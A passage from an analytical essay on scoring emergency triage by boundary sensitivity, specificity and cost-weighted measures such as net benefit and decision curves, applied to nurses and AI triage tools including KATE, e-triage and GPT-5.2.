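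*Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites a similar gap found by Tignanelli and colleagues. Mortality was 30% among patients who met an American criterion for a full trauma team but did not get one, compared with 21% among correctly triaged patients. The few under-triaged patients in the German study all survived.

These gaps don't establish that under-triage caused the extra deaths, because patients whose serious injuries are hard to recognise are also often old and frail. In Norway in 2023, 38 of 254 under-triaged patients died, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*. Of those 38, 36 were older than 64 and 37 had fallen from a low height. Some would surely have died even if a full trauma team had been ready for them. In the matched comparison, some chronic illnesses were still more common among the under-triaged patients after matching.

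It is fairly well established that under-triage delays care when no other safeguard catches the patient. The delay probably causes deaths in some conditions, such as aortic dissection, but nobody has measured how many deaths correct triage would have prevented at the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

### When the department is full

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a false alarm only takes up time and space. This is true when the department is quiet, but when it is crowded, a stable patient assigned to level 2 may take the last bed from someone who is seriously ill. Hinson and colleagues write that over-triage may have "indirect, but equally harmful effects". If enough patients are assigned to level 2, they have to wait too.

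Suppose the nurse in the 200-patient example becomes more cautious and catches five of the ten missed patients, but also raises 45 more false alarms. The nurse now marks 105 patients as urgent instead of 55, and 45 of the 105 truly are. Suppose also that the department has prompt beds for 60 patients and fills them in order of arrival. Before the change, all 40 urgent patients the nurse recognised got a prompt bed. Now about 26 of the 45 do, so fewer urgent patients get prompt care even though the nurse misses fewer of them.

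The example assumes that staff can't tell which level 2 patients are sickest. An experienced nurse often could, but some real departments put so many patients in level 2 that it does little to rank them. In a 2026 study of children's mental health visits, nurses put 83.5% of the children in that level, according to ALiEM's *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, a summary on an emergency medicine education site. Lurie Children's *ER Triage for Children’s Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias*, a Chicago hospital's account of the same study, reports that 57% of visits were over-triaged and 8% were under-triaged. The 57% probably overstates the error, because the researchers judged each level by the care the child later received, and a suicidal child who needs only supervision and conversation is still at high risk on arrival.

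Over-triage is also far more common, with nearly nine over-triaged visits for every under-triaged one in Sax and colleagues' 2023 study. But many of the over-triaged patients could not have taken a level 2 bed. The 1.54 million over-triaged visits outnumber all visits in levels 1 and 2 by about 574,000, so at least that many involved patients in level 3 or 4.

The objection relies on the same harm as the original argument, a high-risk patient having to wait. A false alarm causes that harm only if the department is full, the stable patient gets the bed first, and the person who loses it is seriously ill. After a miss, the high-risk patient is already in the wrong queue. Staff know from the label to watch a level 2 patient who has to wait, but a high-risk patient in level 3 has no such label. A single miss is therefore worse than a single false alarm in most circumstances, though less so in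 a full department. A large number of false alarms can still do more harm in total than a few misses.

The evidence may also make the two errors look more unequal than they are. If a missed dissection ends badly, the patient's record contains both the level 3 rating and the outcome, but if a false alarm delays another patient's treatment, the harm appears in that other patient's record, with nothing to link it to the false alarm. None of these studies measured this harm, and Sax and colleagues say the ideal balance between the two errors is unknown.

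The objection is a good argument against trying to eliminate misses, but not against reporting them separately. In their 2025 study, Sax and colleagues warn that making sure nobody with a possible haemorrhage or dissection is under-triaged "would overwhelm ED resources". An evaluator who reports boundary sensitivity should also report boundary specificity and the number of patients on the urgent side, so that a department can see whether it has room for them.

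### Unequal tolerances in trauma care

Trauma care has gone further than emergency triage by setting different written limits for the two errors. Ambulance crews must decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, and hospitals must decide whether to call out their full trauma team. Researchers usually judge both decisions afterwards by the Injury Severity Score, on which 16 or more counts as severe.

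The American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centres, publishes its criteria in *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022). Trauma researchers usually quote the tolerances from the 2014 edition, which allowed at most 5% under-triage and 25 to 35% over-triage. Those percentages clearly illustrate unequal tolerances, but they should not be quoted as the current rule, because the 2022 standards, as revised in July 2025, now apply. The college released another edition in October 2026 that takes effect in October 2027.

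The two percentages have different denominators, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. In the usual calculation, a grid known as the Cribari matrix, over-triage is the share of patients *with* a full team who turned out not to be severely injured, and under-triage is the share of patients *without* a full team who turned out to be severely injured. The percentages therefore cannot be read as a judgement that one miss is as bad as five to seven false alarms.

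If a hospital sees 1,000 injured patients and calls the full team for 100 of them, the limits of 35% and 5% allow 35 false alarms among those 100 and 45 misses among the other 900. The hospital would meet both limits with more misses than false alarms, and it would have missed 45 of its 110 severely injured patients, or 41%.

The Norwegian registry instead divides by the number of severely injured patients. Its under-triage rate for 2023 was 24.0%, meaning that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients arrived without a trauma team to receive them. That rate can't be compared directly with a 5% limit, because the hypothetical American hospital would do worse on the Norwegian measure while staying within its limit. Anyone who applies a tolerance from trauma care to another classifier has to use the same denominator.

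Clinicians can prefer over-triage to under-triage and still see over-triage as a problem. The German study quotes colleagues who consider over-triage more acceptable, but it also describes over-triage as a burden at night and at weekends, when few staff are on duty.

### Who bears the errors

Both errors affect some groups of patients more than others. In the 2023 Californian data, nurses under-triaged Black patients in 4.0% of visits and White patients in 3.1%. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs, hospital and other factors, the risk was still 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 41.0% higher for Black men than for White women. The definitions rely on the treatment patients received, so if physicians also under-treated Black patients, the true gap would be wider.

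These figures cover under-triage at every level. *Patient Demographic Factors in Emergency Department Triage Acuity and Care Timeliness* examines the boundary between levels 2 and 3 in 5,788 adults under 65 with chest pain. After adjustment for vital signs and other factors, Black patients had 9% lower odds than White patients of being assigned level 2 instead of level 3. The study had no reference standard, so it can't show which group's levels were more accurate.

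*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) avoids some of these problems by holding the illness constant. Researchers filmed four triage cases, each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and showed every nurse one randomly chosen version of each. The 191 nurses under-triaged the White actors 18% of the time, the Black actors 22% and the Hispanic actors 24%. After adjustment, the difference from White actors was only just statistically significant for Hispanic actors and not significant for Black actors. Where the nurses would have sent the patients did not differ between the groups. Only a quarter of the invited nurses took part. The experiment gives limited support to the idea that bias contributes to the gap.

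Studies disagree about whether older patients are more likely to be under-triaged. Hinson and colleagues studied patients in Brazil whom nurses had placed in level 3. The odds that a patient belonged in level 1 or 2 were 50% higher for people aged 70 and over than for those under 30. In California, the adjusted risk of under-triage was about a third lower for patients aged 80 and over than for young adults. Different reference standards may explain the conflict. The Brazilian physicians could use their judgement to classify an older patient as high-risk, while the Californian definitions required a critical treatment, which frail patients may not receive or want.

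A department can't correct every such gap by telling nurses to be more cautious. In California, Black patients were both under-triaged and over-triaged more often than White patients, with an adjusted risk of over-triage 4.6% higher. Black children had the same combination in the study of children's mental health visits. Putting more Black patients in level 2 across the board would reduce under-triage but increase over-triage. To reduce both, nurses or an AI system would need to get better at identifying which Black patients are at high risk.

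## What overall accuracy hides and boundary scores show

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an AI system would find the high-risk patients that nurses miss, because a system can triage most patients correctly and still miss most of the urgent ones. Evaluators can score the same triage decisions in at least four ways. As before, *r* is the reference level and *a* is the level that the nurse or system assigned.

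| Score | Count the patients for whom | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | *a* equals *r* | All patients |
| Accuracy within one level | *a* and *r* differ by 1 at most | All patients |
| Boundary sensitivity | *r* and *a* are both 1 or 2 | Patients for whom *r* is 1 or 2 |
| Boundary specificity | *r* and *a* are both 3, 4 or 5 | Patients for whom *r* is 3, 4 or 5 |

Suppose two systems each triage 200 patients, 50 of whom belong in level 2, and each makes 40 mistakes. The first system gives level 3 to 40 patients who belong in level 4, and the second gives level 3 to 40 patients who belong in level 2. Both have an exact accuracy of 80%, and both are within one level every time. But the first has a boundary sensitivity of 100%, while the second's is 20%.

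Accuracy within one level is especially forgiving because most patients belong near the middle of the scale. A panel of three clinicians set the levels for the 729 records in the KATE gold set. A rule that gave everyone level 3 would be within one level for 87% of these patients, but it would miss all 150 who belonged in level 1 or 2.

### What KATE's 80% measures

The best-known boundary result is for KATE, a machine-learning model that predicts ESI levels. Ivanov and colleagues found that KATE matched the panel's level for 75.9% of the gold-set patients, compared with 59.8% for the triage nurses. On the boundary between levels 2 and 3, they reported accuracy of 80% for KATE and 41.4% for the nurses.

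Those figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the journal version, Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2021), gives KATE's exact accuracy as 75.7%, a difference of about one patient, and the other three figures are the same. Both versions describe KATE's boundary accuracy as 93.2% higher than the nurses'. That is the relative increase from 41.4% to 80%, a gap of 38.6 percentage points. ENA's figure of about 43% for nurses at point B probably covers only adults, since the nurses gave level 2 to 42.7% of the adults who belonged there.

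This accuracy "on the boundary" doesn't reflect mistakes in both directions, as it should. The preprint's tables show that the 80% is 116 of the 145 patients whom the panel put in level 2, and the 41.4% is 60 of the same 145. Neither figure includes patients who belonged in levels 3 to 5. A system that gave everyone level 2 would therefore score 100%, even though its exact accuracy would be 20% and it would raise 579 false alarms.

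So the published figure is a sensitivity, or very nearly so. Unlike boundary sensitivity as defined above, it leaves out the five level 1 patients and counts a level 2 patient assigned level 1 as a mistake, even though level 1 is on the correct side of the boundary.

Ivanov and colleagues argue that KATE's sensitivity didn't come from extra false alarms, since it over-triaged 6.9% of level 3 patients and the nurses over-triaged 7.9%. This check is fair but incomplete, because patients who belong in level 4 or 5 can also end up in level 2.

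### Counting both kinds of error

The preprint contains enough numbers to work out both boundary scores. For KATE, the calculation goes like this:

1. KATE gave level 2 to 116 of the 145 level 2 patients and level 1 to none of them.
2. It gave level 1 to three patients, all of whom belonged there. The other two level 1 patients got a less urgent level, which may or may not have been level 2. KATE therefore placed between 119 and 121 of the 150 high-risk patients on the urgent side.
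3. It gave level 1 or 2 to 147 patients altogether. Subtracting the 119 to 121 leaves 26 to 28 false alarms among the 579 patients who belonged in levels 3 to 5.

The same steps work for the nurses and for two of the three clinicians, using the levels they chose before the panel discussed its disagreements. (The third clinician left six records without a level.)

| | High-risk patients found, of 150 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 579 | Specificity |
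|---|---|---|---|---|
| KATE | 119–121 | 79–81% | 26–28 | 95–96% |
| Triage nurses | 61–66 | 41–44% | 23–28 | 95–96% |
| Clinician 1 | 114–116 | 76–77% | 16–18 | 97% |
| Clinician 2 | 116–118 | 77–79% | 19–21 | 96–97% |

KATE still did better than the nurses. It found at least 53 more high-risk patients and raised at most five more false alarms. A department that followed KATE would have classified 147 patients as urgent instead of 89. That is a real burden, but nearly all of the extra 58 were urgent by the panel's standard.

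KATE did about as well as the individual clinicians. It found a few more high-risk patients than either of them and raised somewhat more false alarms, measured against a standard those clinicians had helped set.

Some of KATE's lead over the nurses came from patients with abnormal vital signs. Of 35 patients with a markedly fast pulse, KATE matched the panel on 34 and the nurses matched the panel on 13. One of KATE's inputs was the number of vital signs in the danger range, so it was unlikely to miss a fast pulse. A nurse in a busy department may miss one, or may notice it and judge that it doesn't matter, as ENA advises for the 34-year-old with a pulse of 102. We can't tell from the gold set which of these explains the nurses' lower agreement with the panel.

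### How much 150 patients can show

The gold set has 729 records, but the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends only on the number of high-risk patients. Ivanov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 87% for KATE's 80% sensitivity at level 2, and 33 to 49% for the nurses'. These intervals are so far apart that chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The clinicians' intervals overlap almost entirely with KATE's.

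An evaluator would need about 680 level 2 patients to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within three percentage points. With the gold set's mix of patients, that means about 3,400 records, each read by three clinicians. Deliberately selecting more high-risk patients could reduce this work, since sensitivity doesn't depend on how common they are. But exact accuracy does depend on the mix, so the evaluator would have to reweight it.

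The average also conceals a failure. Splitting the 145 level 2 patients by age gives:

| | Adults given level 2, of 131 | Children given level 2, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| KATE | 112 (85%) | 4 (29%) |
| Triage nurses | 56 (43%) | 4 (29%) |
| Clinician 1 | 103 (79%) | 8 (57%) |
| Clinician 2 | 103 (79%) | 10 (71%) |

KATE did no better than the nurses at recognising level 2 children. The third clinician gave level 2 to 12 of the 14, so the notes probably contained enough information to identify most of them. With only 14 children, KATE's interval of 7 to 50% is too wide to show how poorly it did, but even the top is far below its result for adults. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that KATE needs more work on critically ill children.

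This matters outside the study because hospitals now use KATE. TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tried it in two emergency departments and then began introducing it in the rest. The current version may well be better with children, but a hospital should want a boundary score for children before relying on it.

An error rate can also be imprecise when it is based on many trials. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports emergencies separately from overall accuracy and finds that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4 to 8%. The published interval is 1.8 to 15.9%, presumably because errors cluster in particular cases or chatbots. Asking 15 chatbots about the same difficult patient gives much less information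 than asking about 15 different patients.

### Systems that call almost everyone urgent

KATE's low rate of false alarms is not typical. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on 353 visits to a children's hospital, using the nurse's triage level as the reference. When working from short summaries, MedLLaMA2-7B under-triaged only 1.7% of patients, the lowest rate of the nine models tested that way, but it gave 81.1% too urgent a level. The model that agreed with the nurses most often under-triaged 22.2%. Ranking the models by under-triage alone would therefore put MedLLaMA2-7B first, even though it barely sorted patients by urgency.

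A larger test shows how several respectable-looking scores can fail together. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared two AI triage tools on 10,030 hospital visits. One was the language model GPT-5.2 with a set of instructions. The other used a statistical model to choose the level and a language model for the wording. Besides exact accuracy, Heerschap and colleagues report an "acceptable" accuracy, which also accepts a level one step too urgent. Their breakdown by level makes it possible to calculate the boundary scores, and also the scores of a rule that gives everyone level 2:

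| | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model | Level 2 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 57.5% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| "Acceptable" accuracy | 86.1% | 67.2% | 87.8% |
| Under-triage at any level | 13.1% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Boundary sensitivity | 91% | 59% | 100% |
| Boundary specificity | 34–35% | 50–51% | 0% |

The constant rule beats both tools on acceptable accuracy and under-triage, and it also beats the statistical model on exact accuracy. Its weakness is visible only in its specificity. Specificity also shows that GPT-5.2 put about two thirds of the less urgent patients in level 1 or 2, and so classed 81% of all patients as urgent.

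These tools might do better in an ordinary department. Every patient in the test was ill enough to be admitted, and only 43 of the 10,030 had a recorded level of 4 or 5, so the "less urgent" patients were unusually ill. The nurses who assigned the reference levels also had vital signs, which the tools did not. But the statistical model's results are probably too favorable, because the researchers tested it on the same visits they had used to fit it.

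The same data show why the under-triage rate can't replace boundary sensitivity. The statistical model under-triaged 2.3 times as many patients as GPT-5.2, but it missed 4.7 times as many at the boundary. Most of the patients GPT-5.2 under-triaged were level 1 patients assigned level 2, so they stayed on the urgent side of the boundary. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark in which models assign ESI levels from triage conversations, reports an under-triage rate and three general measures, and Claude Fable 5 did best on all three general measures. The benchmark's under-triage rate also covers every level, so it can't show how many high-risk patients a model would leave waiting.

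### When emergencies are rare

Two-way accuracy merges the five levels into two groups, levels 1 to 2 and levels 3 to 5, and measures the share of patients placed in the correct group. It ignores harmless confusions between levels 4 and 5, but it can still hide many misses. In the gold set, a rule that flagged nobody would be 79% accurate, because 579 of the 729 patients belonged in levels 3 to 5. The nurses missed more than half of the high-risk patients but were still 84 to 85% accurate by this measure, and KATE was about 92% accurate.

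A rule that flags nobody has higher overall accuracy when emergencies are rarer. In the Californian records that Sax and colleagues analysed, about 3% of patients had a critical intervention. Nurses using the ESI placed 65.9% of those patients and 83.4% of the others on the correct side of the threshold, so their two-way accuracy was about 83%. A rule that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate while missing every critically ill patient.

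The 3% is an estimate based on the published sensitivity and specificity and the 18.1% of all patients in levels 1 and 2. Only a prevalence of about 3% fits all three figures. However, Sax and colleagues also print a "positive predictive value" of 3.3 and a "negative predictive value" of 0.4. If 3.3% of the patients in levels 1 and 2 had a critical intervention, the prevalence would be about 0.85%, and flagging nobody would be about 99% accurate. A negative predictive value is normally the share of unflagged patients who were not urgent, which should be close to 100% here. At a prevalence of 0.85%, the 0.4 would fit the opposite, the percentage of unflagged patients who *were* urgent.

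Other numbers in the paper rule out that reading. At a prevalence of 0.85%, the whole dataset could contain only about 15,400 misses, yet 24,181 level 3 patients received an emergency drug that the study counts as a critical intervention. The 0.4 is more likely a mislabelled negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of urgent patients left unflagged divided by the share of non-urgent patients left unflagged (34.1% divided by 83.4%, or 0.41). The corresponding positive ratio would be 4.0, not the printed 3.3, so at least one number remains unexplained. With a prevalence of 3%, about 11% of patients in levels 1 and 2 had a critical intervention, compared with 1.3% of those in levels 3 to 5.

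The example holds whichever prevalence is right, because the ESI's two-way accuracy is about 83% either way, well below that of a rule that flags no one.

### What the boundary leaves out

Boundary scores discard a lot of information. KATE's level differed from the panel's for 176 gold-set patients, but only 55 to 59 of those errors crossed the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Most of the rest were confusions among levels 3, 4 and 5. For example, KATE assigned too urgent a level to 46 of the 92 level 5 patients, and the nurses did so for 71.

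Such errors are less dangerous but can still do harm. Many departments treat levels 4 and 5 in a separate area, while level 3 patients may wait hours for the main area. Hinson and colleagues also kept level 3 apart from the lower levels for this reason. In the Californian data, nurses gave level 4 or 5 to only half of the patients who turned out to need little care. Sax and colleagues think this may have added to crowding, which delays level 2 patients. A department concerned about this can calculate a second sensitivity and specificity at the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

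The boundary scores also don't count confusion between levels 1 and 2 as an error. In one of Heerschap and colleagues' cases, the triage nurse assigned level 1 to a man in his sixties with worsening back pain, leg weakness and loss of bowel control. GPT-5.2 gave him level 2 in all 20 runs and listed a serious spinal cause. The statistical model gave him level 3, and the tool's diagnosis was low back pain. The boundary scores rightly count the level 3 rating as a miss, but they count the level 2 rating as a success, though a patient who needs a lifesaving intervention may not be able to wait even a few minutes. In the larger test, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 67.1% of the level 1 patients, almost all of them by one level.

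Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how far off an error is. A level 2 patient rated level 5 counts as one miss, the same as one rated level 3, although a nurse is probably less likely to look again at the patient rated level 5.

Sensitivity and specificity don't always show which system is better. GPT-5.2 had the higher sensitivity and the statistical model had the higher specificity. GPT-5.2 avoided about 1,960 misses but added roughly 640 false alarms, so it is the better system for anyone who thinks a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. Where high-risk patients are a small minority, a more sensitive system will often add many more false alarms than it prevents misses. Whether it is still the better system depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

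## Setting the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm

The *cost ratio* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. A department that would accept up to nine needless level 2 ratings to keep one high-risk patient out of the waiting room has a cost ratio of 9. The ratio determines how likely danger has to be before a classifier should raise an alarm, and it can be used to compare classifiers that make different mixes of errors. The arithmetic is fairly uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about whether scoring at a single ratio is enough, and it is often unclear who should choose the ratio.

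### Two things called a threshold

Researchers use the word "threshold" both for a boundary on the severity scale, such as the one between levels 2 and 3, and for a probability cut-off. The boundary determines which patients count as high-risk. A *probability cut-off* is the predicted risk above which a classifier raises an alarm. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a 15% chance of belonging in level 1 or 2. The model flags the patient if the cut-off is 10% but not if it is 20%, even though the patient and the definition of level 2 are the same in both cases.

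Lowering the cut-off catches more high-risk patients but raises more false alarms, while moving the boundary changes which patients count as high-risk. A good model can therefore score poorly at the right boundary because its developer chose a bad cut-off. Nurses don't state probabilities, so their cut-off is implicit, and an evaluator sees only the resulting sensitivity and specificity.

### From costs to a cut-off

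Let *q* be the probability that a patient is high-risk. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, both measured relative to the right decision for the same patient.

1. An alarm is a mistake if the patient is not high-risk, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *F*.
2. Raising no alarm is a mistake if the patient is high-risk, so its expected cost is *q* × *M*.
3. The alarm costs less whenever *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*. Rearranged, this means that *q* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

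The best cut-off is therefore:

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a price on a death. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is 9 times as bad, 5% if it is 19 times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove the same result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and use it to show that two-way accuracy ranks classifiers by their total cost when *p* is 50%. A team that picks the more accurate classifier has therefore in effect decided that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy.

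The derivation works only if the probabilities are right, a property called *calibration*. Among patients given a 10% risk by a calibrated model, about 10% are high-risk. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so any score based only on ranking stays the same. But a patient with a 40% risk is now given a 4% risk, which is below a 10% cut-off.

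The derivation also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many others there are. This assumption fails in a full department, because one more false alarm may take a bed from someone who is seriously ill. Flores and colleagues treat allocating a fixed number of places as a different kind of problem. If a department has 60 prompt beds, it should give them to the 60 patients at highest risk, and the cut-off is then the sixtieth patient's risk.

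### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the link between costs and cut-offs to score prediction models. Their score is called *net benefit*:

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

*TP* (true positives) is the number of high-risk patients the classifier flags, *FP* (false positives) is the number of false alarms, *n* is the number of patients assessed, and *p* is the cut-off set by the costs. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *F*/*M*, so at a cost ratio of 9 each false alarm cancels one ninth of a true positive. The formula has no separate term for misses, but they count in full because each one lowers *TP* by one. A perfect classifier's net benefit equals the prevalence of high-risk patients.

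Take an invented department with 1,000 patients, 200 of them high-risk, and two classifiers that each assign ESI levels:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| Misses | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 60 |
| Errors that don't cross the 2/3 boundary | 50 | 140 |

A is more accurate, but B makes 80 fewer misses and 60 more false alarms. Counting only these boundary errors, B is better if a miss is more than 0.75 (60/80) times as bad as a false alarm. B also makes 90 more errors of other kinds, such as giving a 3 to a patient who should have had a 4. Even if each of those were as bad as a false alarm, B would be better if a miss were more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

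Net benefit also makes it possible to compare both classifiers with a rule that flags everyone:

| Cost ratio | Cut-off *p* | A | B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.120 | −0.600 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.111 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.158 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.192 |

At *p* = 0.1, for example, B scores 180/1,000 − (60/1,000) × (1/9), which is 0.173. Flagging everyone scores 0.111 and A scores 0.100, so at this ratio a department would do better to treat all 1,000 patients as urgent than to rely on A. If the department rejects that conclusion because it has far too few beds, either its cost ratio is below 8, the point at which A and flagging everyone score the same, or each false alarm does more harm as the number of false alarms grows.

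At every cost ratio from 0.75 to 37, using B is better than using A, flagging everyone or flagging nobody. A nurse who thinks the ratio is 5 and a manager who thinks it is 30 can therefore agree to use B without agreeing on the ratio.

Real systems may have a much smaller advantage over flagging everyone. In Heerschap and colleagues' test on 10,030 hospital visits, GPT-5.2 avoided roughly 1,370 of the false alarms that flagging everyone would have raised, but it missed roughly 540 high-risk patients. Flagging everyone would therefore have been better if a miss was more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.2 would probably compare better in an ordinary department, where fewer patients are ill enough to be admitted.

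A safety target is often simpler, such as a minimum sensitivity of 90%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that such minimums have no basis in decision theory, because the cut-off needed to reach them depends on the model and the patients. B has a sensitivity of exactly 90%, but a classifier with 600 false alarms could have the same sensitivity, and flagging everyone achieves 100%. Raising B's sensitivity to 95% would find ten more patients. At a cost ratio of 9, that is worth 50 more false alarms but not 500.

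### Systems that predict outcomes first

The best-known triage system built on probability cut-offs is e-triage, developed at Johns Hopkins University. In *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018), Levin, Toerper and colleagues tested it on 172,726 emergency visits. E-triage uses vital signs, the main complaint and medical history to predict a patient's risk of needing critical care, an emergency procedure or admission to hospital. It then converts those risks into a triage level, rather than trying to reproduce the level a nurse or an expert would choose.

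*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) explains how a tool now used at three American emergency departments converts predicted risks into triage levels. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the predicted risk of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital) or of emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. In such a system, probability cut-offs form the boundary between levels 2 and 3, so whoever sets them also decides what level 2 means.

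The developers mainly wanted to reduce harm from crowding, and they started with the large number of patients in level 3. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, 50 to 70% of American emergency patients are in that level, and they tend to wait longest. *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017) reports that after a year of e-triage at Johns Hopkins Hospital, the share in level 3 had fallen from 70% to 50%.

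A smaller level 3 isn't necessarily better, but the 2018 study gives some evidence that e-triage picked the right patients to move up. For the comparison, the researchers had e-triage assign the same share of patients to each level as the nurses had, so that it couldn't look better just by flagging more people. It would have moved 14,326 patients up from level 3. Of these, 6.2% needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of level 3 patients. Levin, his colleague Jeremiah Hinson and Johns Hopkins are entitled to royalties from the technology, according to a disclosure in ACEP Now.

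Matching the nurses' distribution is a fair way to compare two systems, but it sets the cut-offs by how many patients the nurses happened to identify as urgent, without showing that this was the right number.

### Are the cut-offs ad hoc?

Ivanov and colleagues, who built KATE to predict the ESI level directly, criticise e-triage and a similar system for applying "ad-hoc thresholds" to predicted outcomes. They give several reasons:

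- Some very urgent conditions, such as anaphylaxis, low blood sugar and opioid overdose, don't reliably lead to the outcomes these systems predict.
- The systems don't estimate how many resources a patient will need, which is what separates ESI levels 3, 4 and 5.
- Nobody knows the right cut-offs in advance, and optimising them is less efficient and more dependent on the particular hospital than learning the levels from examples.

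The point about anaphylaxis is valid, but the problem is the choice of outcome, not the cut-off. A patient who recovers after one injection of epinephrine may have a very low risk of death or intensive care, so a cut-off low enough to flag that patient would flag nearly everyone. The developers would have to predict a different outcome, such as the need for the injection. The point about resources is also correct, but it concerns the boundaries below level 3.

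The claim that nobody knows the cut-offs in advance is weaker. If someone states the costs and the model is calibrated, the formula gives the cut-off before anyone looks at the results. The claim holds when nobody has stated the costs. In describing the tool, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues write only that "specific thresholds" trigger levels 1 and 2. They give neither the values nor a cost ratio that would justify them.

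Predicting the level directly doesn't avoid the choice either. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of belonging in level 2 and a 60% chance of belonging in level 3. If it picks the most likely level, it will answer 3, which is right if a miss is as bad as a false alarm and wrong if a miss is nine times as bad. If KATE picks the most likely level, as classifiers of its kind normally do, it has a cut-off of around 50% that nobody chose by weighing misses against false alarms. KATE also learned the risk tolerance of the clinicians who corrected its training labels, without anyone having to write it down.

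Ivanov and colleagues regard independence from the hospital as an advantage, while Levin thinks each hospital needs its own model. In the 2017 article, he explains that patients who come by ambulance to Howard County General Hospital are usually much sicker than the others, while some patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital take an ambulance to the emergency department to get food. A model calibrated at Howard County would tend to overestimate the risk of ambulance patients at Johns Hopkins, so a 10% cut-off there would no longer correspond to a real risk of 10%. This is a strong argument for checking calibration at each site. The costs of misses and false alarms probably also differ between sites, since some departments have more spare beds than others.

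### One cut-off or a range

The case for scoring a classifier at one cut-off is that a department has to decide whether or not to give each patient a level 2. A department that uses a cut-off of 10% has no reason to care how the model would perform at 60%. Vickers and colleagues add in their 2019 guide that if nobody can say whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low, the model can't be used to make decisions, and there is no point in assessing its clinical value.

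Flores and colleagues accept that each decision needs a cut-off, but point out that an evaluator often doesn't know which one to use. Their example is tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Guidance has variously recommended offering it to women whose risk exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model that does best at one of these cut-offs may not do best at the others, and an evaluator can't tell this from a score at only one cut-off.

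A *decision curve* deals with the problem by plotting net benefit over a range of cut-offs, with flagging everyone and flagging nobody as comparisons. The table for A and B is a small decision curve in numbers. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) used decision curves to compare four models with the ESI on data from a US national survey of emergency visits. All four models had a higher net benefit than the ESI across the range of cut-offs considered. That is more convincing than an advantage at a single cut-off, because a reader who disagrees with the researchers about the cost ratio can still accept the result.

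Another option is a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best on average when a model reports the true probabilities. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the patient was high-risk, 0 if not). Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score averages the cost of errors over every possible cost ratio.

If costs are scaled so that a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, the best cut-off is *c*. A model that gives a high-risk patient a predicted risk of *q* misses that patient at every cut-off above *q*. Adding up the cost 1 − *c* over those cut-offs gives (1 − *q*)²/2, which is half the squared error. The same calculation for a patient who isn't high-risk gives *q*²/2. A low Brier score therefore means low average costs when every cut-off from 0 to 1 counts equally.

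That is also the problem with it. Half of those cut-offs are above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and hardly anyone in emergency triage believes that. Assel and colleagues made this objection in 2017, arguing that the Brier score gives weight to cost ratios no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues respond with a bounded version that averages only over a plausible range, from *a* to *b*:

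1. Replace every predicted risk below *a* with *a*, and every one above *b* with *b*.
2. Calculate the Brier score of these adjusted predictions.
3. Subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment.
4. Divide by *b* − *a*.

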